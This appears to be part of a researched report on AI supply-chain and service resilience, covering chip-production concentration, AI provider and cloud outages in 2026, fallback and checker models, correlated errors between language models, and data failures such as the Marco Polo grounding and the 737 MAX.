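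There is little sign that the helium disruption reduced the output of advanced chips. TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 41% higher in dollars than a year earlier, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, and its 3-nanometre lines were running at full capacity. Higher prices account for part of the increase, so sales are only indirect evidence of output. Most helium users have long-term contracts, and chipmakers had stockpiles that gave them some weeks to find other sources.

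Asian chipmakers replaced much of their Qatari helium with American helium. In *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, Wang (2026) describes this as a new concentration risk. Switching from one dominant supplier to another restores the supply but does little to diversify it.

### What the remedies cost

A stockpile of chips works immediately, but it can cover only repairs, not growth. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, replacing three years of 3.3% annual losses in a fleet of 100,000 would take about 10,000 spares and cost $300 million. Preserving a year of growth would take 100,000 spares and cost $3 billion, and the chips would lose much of their value in storage. An operator that could afford them would do better to use them right away.

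Second suppliers take about two years to help. The Decoder's *Intel gets a second life* cites a report that Google has ordered more than three million TPUs from Intel for 2028. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) explains that the order is for packaging and that TSMC's packaging lines are full through 2027. Intel would relieve that bottleneck, but someone would still have to make the logic dies for the TPUs it packages.

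HotHardware's *Intel Foundry Challenges TSMC Dominance With Massive Google AI Chip Order* describes an unconfirmed plan in which TSMC would make the main die of Nvidia's 2028 GPUs, and Intel might make part of a second die and do up to a quarter of the packaging. If Intel were the only source of its part, each GPU would need both TSMC's and Intel's factories, so using Intel would add another single point of failure instead of a backup.

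A substitute for a chipmaker must be able to make the whole chip and have enough spare capacity. If TSMC stopped, the other makers of advanced logic, which produce about a tenth of the world's total, would have to expand tenfold to fill the gap. Keeping alternatives running is also expensive. Intel's contract manufacturing business has lost money for years, and Samsung's has probably lost money since 2022.

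New factories in other countries are the most thorough remedy, but also the slowest. TSMC has committed $265 billion to the United States, and its first Arizona plant already makes Blackwell chips. UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій* reports that the second Arizona plant should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, a German plant in 2027 and a second Japanese plant in 2028. These plants would protect against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, but not against a fault in a production process that all TSMC's plants share. A die made in Arizona still needs memory and packaging.

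### Is concentration worth the risk?

Concentrated chip production has advantages. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) attributes TSMC's bargaining power to its lead in advanced technology and its manufacturing scale. TSMC invested $40.64 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and could spread that cost over three-quarters of the contract chip market. If four equal-sized companies split the market, each would have to pay for similar research and machines from a much smaller income, and chips would probably cost more and improve more slowly.

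The system has also held up so far, with chip production growing quickly in 2026 despite a war, a helium crisis and a memory shortage. But these events disrupted TSMC's suppliers and other companies in the supply chain, not TSMC's main factories, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if those factories stopped.

TSMC wouldn't bear the full cost of a halt in production. It would lose its own sales, about $47 billion a quarter at the recent rate, but its customers would lose the products and services they planned to build with the chips. TSMC therefore has less reason to build duplicate factories than its customers have to want them, unless someone else helps pay. Governments gave it $5.1 billion in subsidies in the first nine months of 2026, about an eighth of what it invested. Memory-chip customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines.

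## What happens when an AI provider or its cloud goes offline?

When an AI provider goes offline, every product that calls its models loses access to them at once, and the makers of those products can't fix the fault. Sometimes the provider can't fix it either, because the broken part belongs to a cloud company or data centre that it rents from. Most of these outages end within hours. Customers can also lose access to a model without a technical fault. In June 2026, a US government order made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for 19 days.

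### Three chatbots fail on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for some users within an hour and a half. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The times below come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) and IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which copies Anthropic's status updates.

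| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Anthropic reports errors on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok fails on the web, on phones and on X |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has found the cause |
| 7:43 | A routing error cuts off some users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 8:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 8:25 | Only two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have errors |
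| 9:16 | Claude recovers |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI reports that Grok is fixed |

SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company said its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had suffered an outage, and apologised to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners". Musk promised corrective action, but the company didn't say what caused the outage or name the partners.

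In May, Anthropic agreed to lease all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had struggled to use the data centre for Grok because the site's network equipment was ageing, it mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, and its links to two other campuses more than ten miles away were too slow.

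The Memphis failure probably caused Claude's errors, which began within minutes of Grok's. When Engadget reported the story, Anthropic had blamed an infrastructure problem but hadn't said whether it was in Memphis. Anthropic listed particular models as affected, which fits a partial loss of computing power, since it also uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Grok's failure is odd if Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1. Either the fault hit something that several Memphis sites share, or Grok still used part of the building.

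ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to the others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud failures that morning, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. Some people on X suggested that users had left Claude and Grok for ChatGPT and overloaded it. That fits the timing, since ChatGPT's errors began 80 minutes after Claude's. But OpenAI fixed the routing error while the other two chatbots were still failing, so extra users can't have been the whole cause. They may have contributed to a second period of ChatGPT errors that Xinhua reported.

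The surge would also have had to be very large. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), so raising its load by a tenth would take about 90 million more typical users. Fewer would be enough if they were running coding agents, which use much more computing power than conversations.

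A routing error can overload a service even without extra users. According to OpenAI (2026), a change to its routing settings on 14 July sent far too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity. Some people couldn't load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

The day after the September outages of Grok, Claude and ChatGPT, Xinhua noted that no public information confirmed a shared cause for all three. The evidence suggests that the Grok and Claude outages were probably linked and that the ChatGPT fault may have been a coincidence.

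### How often do AI services fail?

The most widely quoted figures come from Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report service problems. Ookla counted six days of major disruption across ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in the first quarter of 2025, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026).

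Under the definition in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026), a day counts if a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Ookla calculated the median from American reports over 471 days, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026.

This measure exaggerates Claude's problems because Claude grew so quickly. According to NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year*, Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady number only from mid-July, about 195 days into the period. The median of 471 days is the 236th quietest, so if the first 195 were the quietest, Ookla's "normal" day for Claude would be only the 41st quietest of the remaining 276, quieter than about 85% of them. Once Claude had many more users, a modest fault could produce ten times as many reports as that "normal" day.

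The count of major disruption days also doesn't reflect how severe each one was. ChatGPT had only two in early 2026, but one of them, 4 February, brought 55,039 reports, compared with 314,996 for Claude in the entire quarter. Downdetector counts complaints rather than failed requests, and it can't distinguish a full outage from a login problem or from customers reaching their usage limits.

Even so, Claude's growth doesn't fully explain the rise. The other three services had 12 major disruption days in early 2026, at least double their total a year earlier, when all four services together had only six. ChatGPT's ordinary days improved, with its median falling from 2,157 reports a day in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026. The figures are good evidence that Claude had far more bad days than before, but not that it was twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT.

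Researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam studied AI providers' incident records. According to NoCode.tech's summary of the study, ChatGPT had fewer incidents than Claude, but they took longer to fix. The two patterns can produce the same availability percentage, but they call for different precautions. A product can get through a five-minute failure by retrying, but a five-hour failure requires a substitute.

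The availability percentages on providers' status pages are averages. OpenAI's *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) warns that the company's figures combine all subscription levels, models and kinds of error, so an individual customer's availability may differ. On 3 September, a company using Claude Opus 5 had nearly three hours of errors, while one using a Claude model that wasn't on Anthropic's list of those affected may have noticed nothing.

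OpenAI's incident reports for 14, 19 and 23 July 2026 describe disruptions of 40 minutes, 57 minutes and 6 hours 42 minutes, about 8.3 hours in total. If every request had failed during these disruptions, availability for the month would have been 98.9%. If one request in five had failed, it would have been 99.8%. Both figures are too high for the whole month, because OpenAI had other incidents in July. The Next Web counted the one on 25 July as the fourth in four days.

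Frequent failures also make overlaps more likely. Claude had a major disruption on 39 of 90 days in early 2026, or 43%. If the two services failed independently at that rate, almost half of ChatGPT's bad days would also be bad days for Claude. Both failing within the same hour is much less likely, but it wouldn't be surprising over a year.

### When the fault is in the cloud

Luke Kehoe, who led Ookla's analysis, argues that AI is a "deeper single point of failure than cloud alone". Companies that buy AI services are exposed to failures of both the cloud and the provider's own software, which handles logins, picks a model and shares out capacity.

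The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 began with a fault in the address records for DynamoDB, one of Amazon's database services. Before connecting to a service, programs look up its address in the domain name system (DNS). If the record is wrong, they can't reach the database, even if all its machines are working. Extra copies of the database don't help if programs find them all through the same record.

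The failure spread because other AWS services and many AWS customers store information in DynamoDB. A product could stop working even if its maker had never chosen to use DynamoDB. Americans filed more than 315,000 Downdetector reports that day, over four times as many as on ChatGPT's worst day in Ookla's data. Nine days later, a failure in Azure Front Door, which directs traffic to services on Microsoft's cloud, led to nearly 96,000 reports. In November, a Cloudflare fault disrupted OpenAI along with much of the internet.

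OpenAI (2026) describes a cloud failure on 23 July 2026 in more detail. It doesn't name the cloud company.

1. At 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, the cloud company was doing routine work on its network. Its maintenance system mistakenly included extra devices, among them some that carried traffic in and out of its regions.
2. The work removed routes that directed traffic across part of the network. OpenAI's services could no longer reliably reach the other systems they needed, so requests failed or timed out.
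3. At about 8:49, OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region.
4. The cloud company reversed the change, and the region's network recovered at around 11:20.
5. The cloud company's automatic defence against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, then switched on in additional regions and blocked traffic there.
6. OpenAI's engineers got the cloud company to lift the blocks on critical systems and raise its network limits. Everything had recovered by 2:26 p.m.

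The outage lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes, and a safety system caused the second half. OpenAI doesn't explain what triggered the system, but a rush of returning traffic can look like an attack. The system was a shared cause of failure across several regions, so moving work between regions couldn't fully avoid the outage.

OpenAI had also taken 65 minutes to start moving traffic. It now plans to serve more of its products from several regions, automate part of the decision to switch, and practise recovering from the loss of a region. Four days earlier, cloud maintenance had caused a smaller outage by disabling one region's copy of a database that OpenAI's identity service used (OpenAI, 2026). Redirecting traffic ended that outage in less than an hour.

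Protective systems inside the provider can also fail. On 2 June, a settings change made one of OpenAI's internal services open so many connections to a shared component that the component ran out of capacity. ChatGPT logins failed and some models were slow to reply. In Codex, the system that limits how many requests customers can send lost a component it depended on and began rejecting legitimate requests as if the senders had exceeded their limits (OpenAI, 2026).

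A protective system like this fails closed, meaning that it blocks everything when it can't do its job. If it failed open, it would let everything through. A bank vault lock should probably fail closed, and a fire exit lock should fail open. OpenAI's temporary fix stopped the incorrect rejections within about 50 minutes of the start of the incident, well before the rest of the service recovered. Failing open is also risky, because an overloaded service without limits can collapse.

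A provider with working equipment elsewhere can move its models there, though this may take hours. On 26 and 27 March, slow communication between parts of Anthropic's serving system caused errors in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), the company resolved the problem by moving the affected work to other infrastructure, but the incident stayed open for 9 hours and 46 minutes.

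### Losing a model when nothing has broken

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this and other government interventions as amounting to a licensing system.

The order caused a 19-day outage for any product that could use only those models. It lasted about 160 times as long as Claude's errors on 3 September, and would by itself reduce a year's availability to 94.8%. An ordinary reliability calculation would not include this risk, because a government decision can't be predicted from the provider's past failures.

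Technical redundancy doesn't help much here either. Spare chips, extra regions and a second cloud company all protect copies of the same model, and a legally ordered withdrawal removes every copy. Which models become unavailable together depends on whom the order covers. A backup from another American company would have kept working under this order, which applied only to Anthropic, but might not under a rule covering every American developer. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a product could switch to one of them without changing suppliers.

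Lipczynski, a security director at the company Origina, argues in *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* that many organisations discovered through this episode that an outside decision could remove a critical tool almost overnight. Lipczynski doesn't name any of these organisations or estimate their losses, so it is unclear how much harm the withdrawal did. The argument doesn't depend on those figures, because even a contract that entitles a customer to compensation can't oblige a provider to supply a model that the law forbids.

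Providers also retire old models, usually with notice, to free up chips for newer ones. A program that nobody has looked at in a while, perhaps a backup that runs only in emergencies, may still have an old model's name written into it. The program works until the model's retirement date and then fails completely. Keeping a list of every program that calls a model, with each model's retirement date, prevents this and takes little effort.

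A supplier may also cut off a customer over a dispute, a change of policy or a conflict of interest. Anthropic itself faces this risk because SpaceXAI, its landlord in Memphis, sells a competing chatbot. There is no sign that SpaceXAI has used the lease against Anthropic, and the $1.25 billion Anthropic pays it each month is a strong reason not to.

### What products do when their provider fails

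Cursor, a coding tool, had problems on 3 September even though it offers models from several companies. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says Cursor blamed the problems at Grok and Claude. If the Memphis data centre caused both, two of Cursor's suppliers shared a single point of failure. Customers are unlikely to spot this in advance, because AI companies rarely say which data centre runs a given model.

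Product makers who rely on status pages can learn of a failure late. OpenAI opened its incident at 7:58, fifteen minutes after the routing error began, and the fix came nineteen minutes later. A product that waited for the announcement would have lost nearly half the time in which a backup was useful. Pulsetic lists the incident's severity as minor, yet ChatGPT drew more than 340,000 Downdetector reports worldwide, its most in over a year. NoCode.tech advises product makers to test their own AI features every few minutes and record each model's speed and error rate.

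A product also needs a rule for when to switch. If it waits 60 seconds for its usual provider before trying another, every user waits a minute for every answer. Programmers avoid this with a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a provider after several failures in a row and tries it again a few minutes later. Failures can be hard to detect, though. During the June incident, Codex customers got an error message that they had sent too many requests. A program would normally respond by waiting and trying again, when it should have switched.

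The least disruptive backup is often the same model from another seller. Amazon and Google both offer Claude through their own clouds. Anthropic reports that the routing fault of August and September 2025 affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's service, a far smaller share than on Anthropic's own. Xinhua's list of products affected on 3 September 2026 includes only Anthropic's own, and neither Amazon nor Google reported downtime, so customers who reached Claude through them may have been unaffected. This backup gives the same quality of answer, but it wouldn't have helped in June, when the model itself was unavailable.

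Switching to a different company's model protects against more kinds of failure but changes the product's behaviour. The new model may need differently written instructions, will give different answers, and may not be good enough. Some no-code tools don't let users choose a second provider. Those users can only ask the toolmaker what happens when the model goes down.

For less important features, NoCode.tech considers it safer to do without the AI. An online shop can show yesterday's summary of its customer reviews, or hide the summary and keep selling. A support service can queue questions for its staff. This works only if the programmer has already made the AI step a soft dependency, meaning one the rest of the system can run without.

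Interruptions do more damage to agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Someone whose question fails can ask again, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may already have changed some files and not others. It needs a record of what it has finished, similar to a training run's checkpoints, so that it or a substitute can continue without repeating steps such as sending a payment. Even then, recovery isn't always automatic. After the September outage, OpenAI told some people who control Codex remotely that they might need to pair their phones with it again.

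A contract with a second provider also doesn't guarantee spare capacity. If many customers of a failed provider switch to the same rival at once, the rival can run short, as Google's surviving London zones did. Customers can reserve capacity with the second provider, but they then pay for it even while their usual provider is working.

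## Can one AI model stand in for another?

A second AI model can answer questions while the first is offline, or check the first model's answers for mistakes. A model from another company can cover an outage fairly well if the product's maker has prepared for the switch. As a checker, it misses more mistakes than most people would expect, because models from different companies often make the same ones. A stand-in should behave as much like the original as possible, but a checker is useful only where its mistakes differ from the original's.

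### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers tried this kind of checking long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. The majority is rarely wrong if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases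 and compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would be expected to fail together in about 126 cases if their failures were independent. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

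About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Using students from separate universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every one found in the preliminary analysis appeared at both.

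The experiment used short programs for a single problem, and most of the students had little work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce shared failures.

### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

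Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given an explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Define the difficulty of an input as the share of all possible programmers whose programs would get it wrong. If an input has difficulty θ, two programs picked at random both fail on it with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

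probability that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task.

Suppose two AI models are each wrong half the time on the same 10% of questions and always right on the rest. Each is wrong 5% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But on the hard questions both are wrong 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, and those are a tenth of all questions, so both are wrong 2.5% of the time overall, which is ten times as often. The difference of 2.25 percentage points equals the variance in the error rate across questions.

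The second model correctly answers half of the questions the first one gets wrong, compared with the 95% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a beta of about 0.5 in the beta-factor model. Adding more models and taking a majority vote doesn't help in this example, because on a hard question each model is independently wrong half the time, and so is the majority of 31 models.

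Eckhardt and Lee show that voting among several programs is more reliable than using a single program if there is no input that more than half of programmers would get wrong. On inputs that most programmers would get wrong, adding versions makes the result worse. In one of their examples, a typical program fails on one input in 5,000 and the goal is less than one failure in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but it takes 17 when some inputs are harder than others.

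### Do language models make the same mistakes?

When two models are both wrong, comparing their answers reveals the problem only if the answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 12,032 multiple-choice questions answered by 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

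Models may agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. It compares 38 models on ten sets of questions and still finds excess agreement. It measures the similarity of two models by how well a compression program can shrink their answers to unrelated questions when it processes them together. On a scale where 0 is chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Picking a dissimilar model might therefore roughly halve the excess, but the paper doesn't test whether that makes a combined system more reliable.

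The supplier's name is a poor guide to how similar two models are. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more mistakes, but a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated link between them.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong, but this applies to human forecasters too.

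### Do better models agree more?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even after accounting for company and design. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. They asked models to judge which of two answers was better, and compared the verdicts with trusted ones. They then calculated how many independent judges each group was worth:

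n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers. "Open" models are ones that anyone can download, and those in this study were small.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Worth how many independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
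| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All of the above, plus nothing else | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The last row pools all eleven judges. The three leading models come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With an error rate of about 8%, that means when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. If one of them had checked another's answers on this task, it would have been right on only about 40% of the questions the other got wrong. Adding weaker models made the group's errors more independent, but its vote was slightly less accurate than that of the best three. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did best.

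Part of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every good judge disagrees with it, and the study counts that as a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 and Claude sometimes gave the same confident wrong answer. Each leading model made only about 30 mistakes on the 400 pairs, so a few errors in the key would matter.

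Strong models may fail differently from weak ones but similarly to each other. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that the stronger models' failures were more distinct. However, most of the other models were weaker, and many of those made the same simple errors. Hossain and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.07) between leading models and small open ones.

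In the programming study, combining five programs by voting raised the share of problems solved only from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs' errors were independent. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the instructions. But the best pair of models solved 97% of problems, less than the 98% that the strongest model solved alone.

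*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the agents had confused the circle that passes through three points with the smallest circle that contains them.

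Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged only 173. Voting helped much less with the shared mistakes, and at least one trio in twenty still failed on 419 cases.

### What a second model can catch

A different model is still a better checker than the same model asked again. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model, Qwen3-235B, write twelve answers to each question and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen's most common answer was right 37% of the time. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies was right 57% of the time, the highest score possible with those candidates. When Qwen graded its own answers, its choice was right only 30% of the time.

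The gain on graduate-level science questions was under three percentage points, small enough that it could be chance. The panel's majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but all four models gave the same wrong answer on just 3% of the questions. Disagreement among the models is therefore a useful warning, and a product can send the questions they disagree on to a person. Unanimous mistakes were more common on a broad knowledge test, at 14%, partly because multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers to choose from.

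A checker can also make a product less available. If the product withholds each answer until a second model approves it, both models must be up. Two models that are each available 99.5% of the time, and fail independently, are both up 99.0% of the time, so the product is down for about 87 hours a year instead of 44. The product could instead show unchecked answers while the checker is offline, which is reasonable for a film recommendation but not for a drug dose. If the checker is also the stand-in, its answers go unchecked while the first model is down.

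### When many institutions use one model

Shared mistakes also matter when separate institutions use the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. If one bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person can normally try another, but the second application will probably fail too if both banks use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies whether several accurate models trained on one dataset can avoid rejecting the same people.

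Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the employers use one model, three-quarters of the applicants get no interview anywhere, however many employers there are. If 20 employers choose at random, fewer than 1% get no interview. When 20 employers used different language models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, although some of them may have been a poor fit for the job.

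Monoculture has advantages for applicants too. In a simulation where each employer could hire only one person, applicants who were hired were happiest with their jobs when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants got several offers and could choose. Employers did worst in that case. They did best when each used a recent, accurate model, even though those models shared more mistakes than randomly selected ones, so accuracy mattered more to them than diversity.

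### Preparing a stand-in

Covering an outage is easier because the backup doesn't have to make different mistakes from the model it replaces. It has to be online, which is likely but not certain, as the outages of 3 September 2026 showed, and it has to do the job acceptably. Two models with the same test score can behave quite differently. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of models gave different answers to 16% to 76% of the questions on a broad knowledge test, and that even models with nearly equal scores disagreed substantially.

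Developers usually adjust their instructions by trial and error until one model responds well, and the same wording may get longer, vaguer or more cautious answers from another. Switching is harder when the model uses tools. To look up a customer's order, for example, a model writes a request in a fixed format, and formats differ between suppliers. Software can translate the format, but it can't make the backup model use the tool at the right moments. A long document that fits within one model's input limit may not fit within another's. A company that has trained a customised version of the first model usually can't transfer that version to another supplier and has to repeat the training there.

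The company therefore needs test questions with known good answers, which it runs on both models whenever either one changes. Suppose this takes an engineer two weeks at first and two days a month afterwards, at $800 a day, or about $27,000 in the first year. In the earlier office assistant example, a backup saved about 39 hours of downtime a year, so each hour saved costs roughly $700. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a backup is poor value for a small internal tool and good value for a shop that loses thousands of dollars per hour of downtime.

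A backup model can be useful even if it is less accurate than the original. If 100 questions arrive per hour, the backup answers about 3,900 a year that would otherwise get no answer. If it is wrong 10% of the time and the original 5%, it gives about 195 more wrong answers to those questions than the original would have.

A checker costs more to run than a backup, because it has to process every question, not just those that arrive during an outage. Using two models of similar price roughly doubles the bill. Cost also held back N-version programming, since N versions cost around N times as much as one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). Language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write, but someone still has to update every version when the specification changes.

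### One model on three kinds of chip

The closest substitute for a model is the same model running on different hardware, but even this introduces its own faults. Anthropic aims for Claude to answer equally well on Amazon's, Nvidia's and Google's chips. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised software, so engineers have to check every change on all three.

The hidden fault in Google's TPU software in 2025 shows how hard this is. When Claude chooses its next word, the software ranks the candidates by probability. On TPUs, several chips share this work, and some steps used 16-bit numbers while others used more precise 32-bit ones. As a result, the steps sometimes produced different results for which word was most likely, and the software dropped that word from consideration. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, and removing it in August 2025 exposed the hidden fault, a separate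 problem in a shortcut for finding the most likely words quickly.

The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests. Its behaviour also changed depending on whether debugging tools were running. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

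Using several kinds of chip spreads such faults out without necessarily reducing them. Suppose the software for each kind develops one two-week fault a year. A company that uses one kind of chip has one fault a year, which affects all its users. A company that divides its users equally among three kinds has three faults a year, each affecting a third of its users. Either way, the average user is affected for two weeks a year. With three kinds, no fault affects everyone, but each one produces fewer complaints and is harder to notice.

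Fixes can also reach customers at different times. Anthropic corrected its separate routing fault on 4 September 2025, but the fix did not reach all of Amazon's customers until 18 September. But customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google avoided both TPU faults. A product maker who noticed the bad answers could have switched to Amazon or Google, but an automatic failover would not have triggered, because Claude was still answering every request.

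## What happens when an AI system's data are missing or wrong?

An AI system usually fails visibly when its data stop arriving. When the data arrive late or wrong, the system normally keeps running and produces normal-looking results from bad inputs. Nothing signals a fault, so no failover starts and no alarm alerts the engineers.

### Stopped, late or wrong

Missing data are easy to detect. If a sensor should report every second, a timer can raise an alarm after three seconds of silence. Detecting a wrong reading takes a second source to compare it with. If a thermometer reads 21°C in a room at 26°C, the number looks normal, and a model will base a prediction on it as it would on a correct one. Lin and Zhang warn that data failures often "propagate invisibly" into models and applications. One of their examples is faulty carbon dioxide sensors that skew a building's ventilation. Silent data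 corruption in chips is also hard to catch because the wrong values look normal.

Data that were correct when recorded can be wrong by the time a system uses them. A car on a motorway covers about 15 metres in half a second, so a camera image that is half a second old shows the car ahead in the wrong place. Processing can also be too slow even when the data arrive on time. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI inspector that works more slowly than the production line it monitors, so it skips some products and defective ones pass.

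Software can turn missing data into wrong data by filling the gap. If a market feed fails and a program keeps reusing the last price it received, the market will look calm.

The passenger ferry Marco Polo ran aground off Sweden in October 2023 after its navigation system replaced missing GPS data with estimates. No AI was involved. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), a fault in a GPS receiver cut off the ship's position signal at 02:00. The electronic chart switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. Alarms sounded on and off for ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them and did nothing more, although they could have switched to a second, working receiver.

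The chart was based on a drift of two degrees to starboard, but the ship was drifting two or three degrees to port. At 17 knots, an error of four or five degrees puts a ship 1.2 to 1.5 nautical miles further off course every hour. The planned route passed only 0.8 miles from the island of Hanö, so the error could use up that margin in 30 to 40 minutes. The ship sailed north for two hours, passed the island on the wrong side and hit a shoal.

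The chart still placed the ship on its route, so the crew carried on and ran aground again eleven minutes later. The master told rescuers that the ship was drifting in 30 metres of water. An operator ashore could see this was wrong because the ship's tracking transmitter was still broadcasting its true position. Nobody was hurt, but the damaged hull spilled heavy fuel oil into the bay.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

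The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when an automatic control acts on one wrong reading. The control, called MCAS, was conventional software, not AI. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which made the control column feel too light when the nose was unusually high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two vanes to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one.

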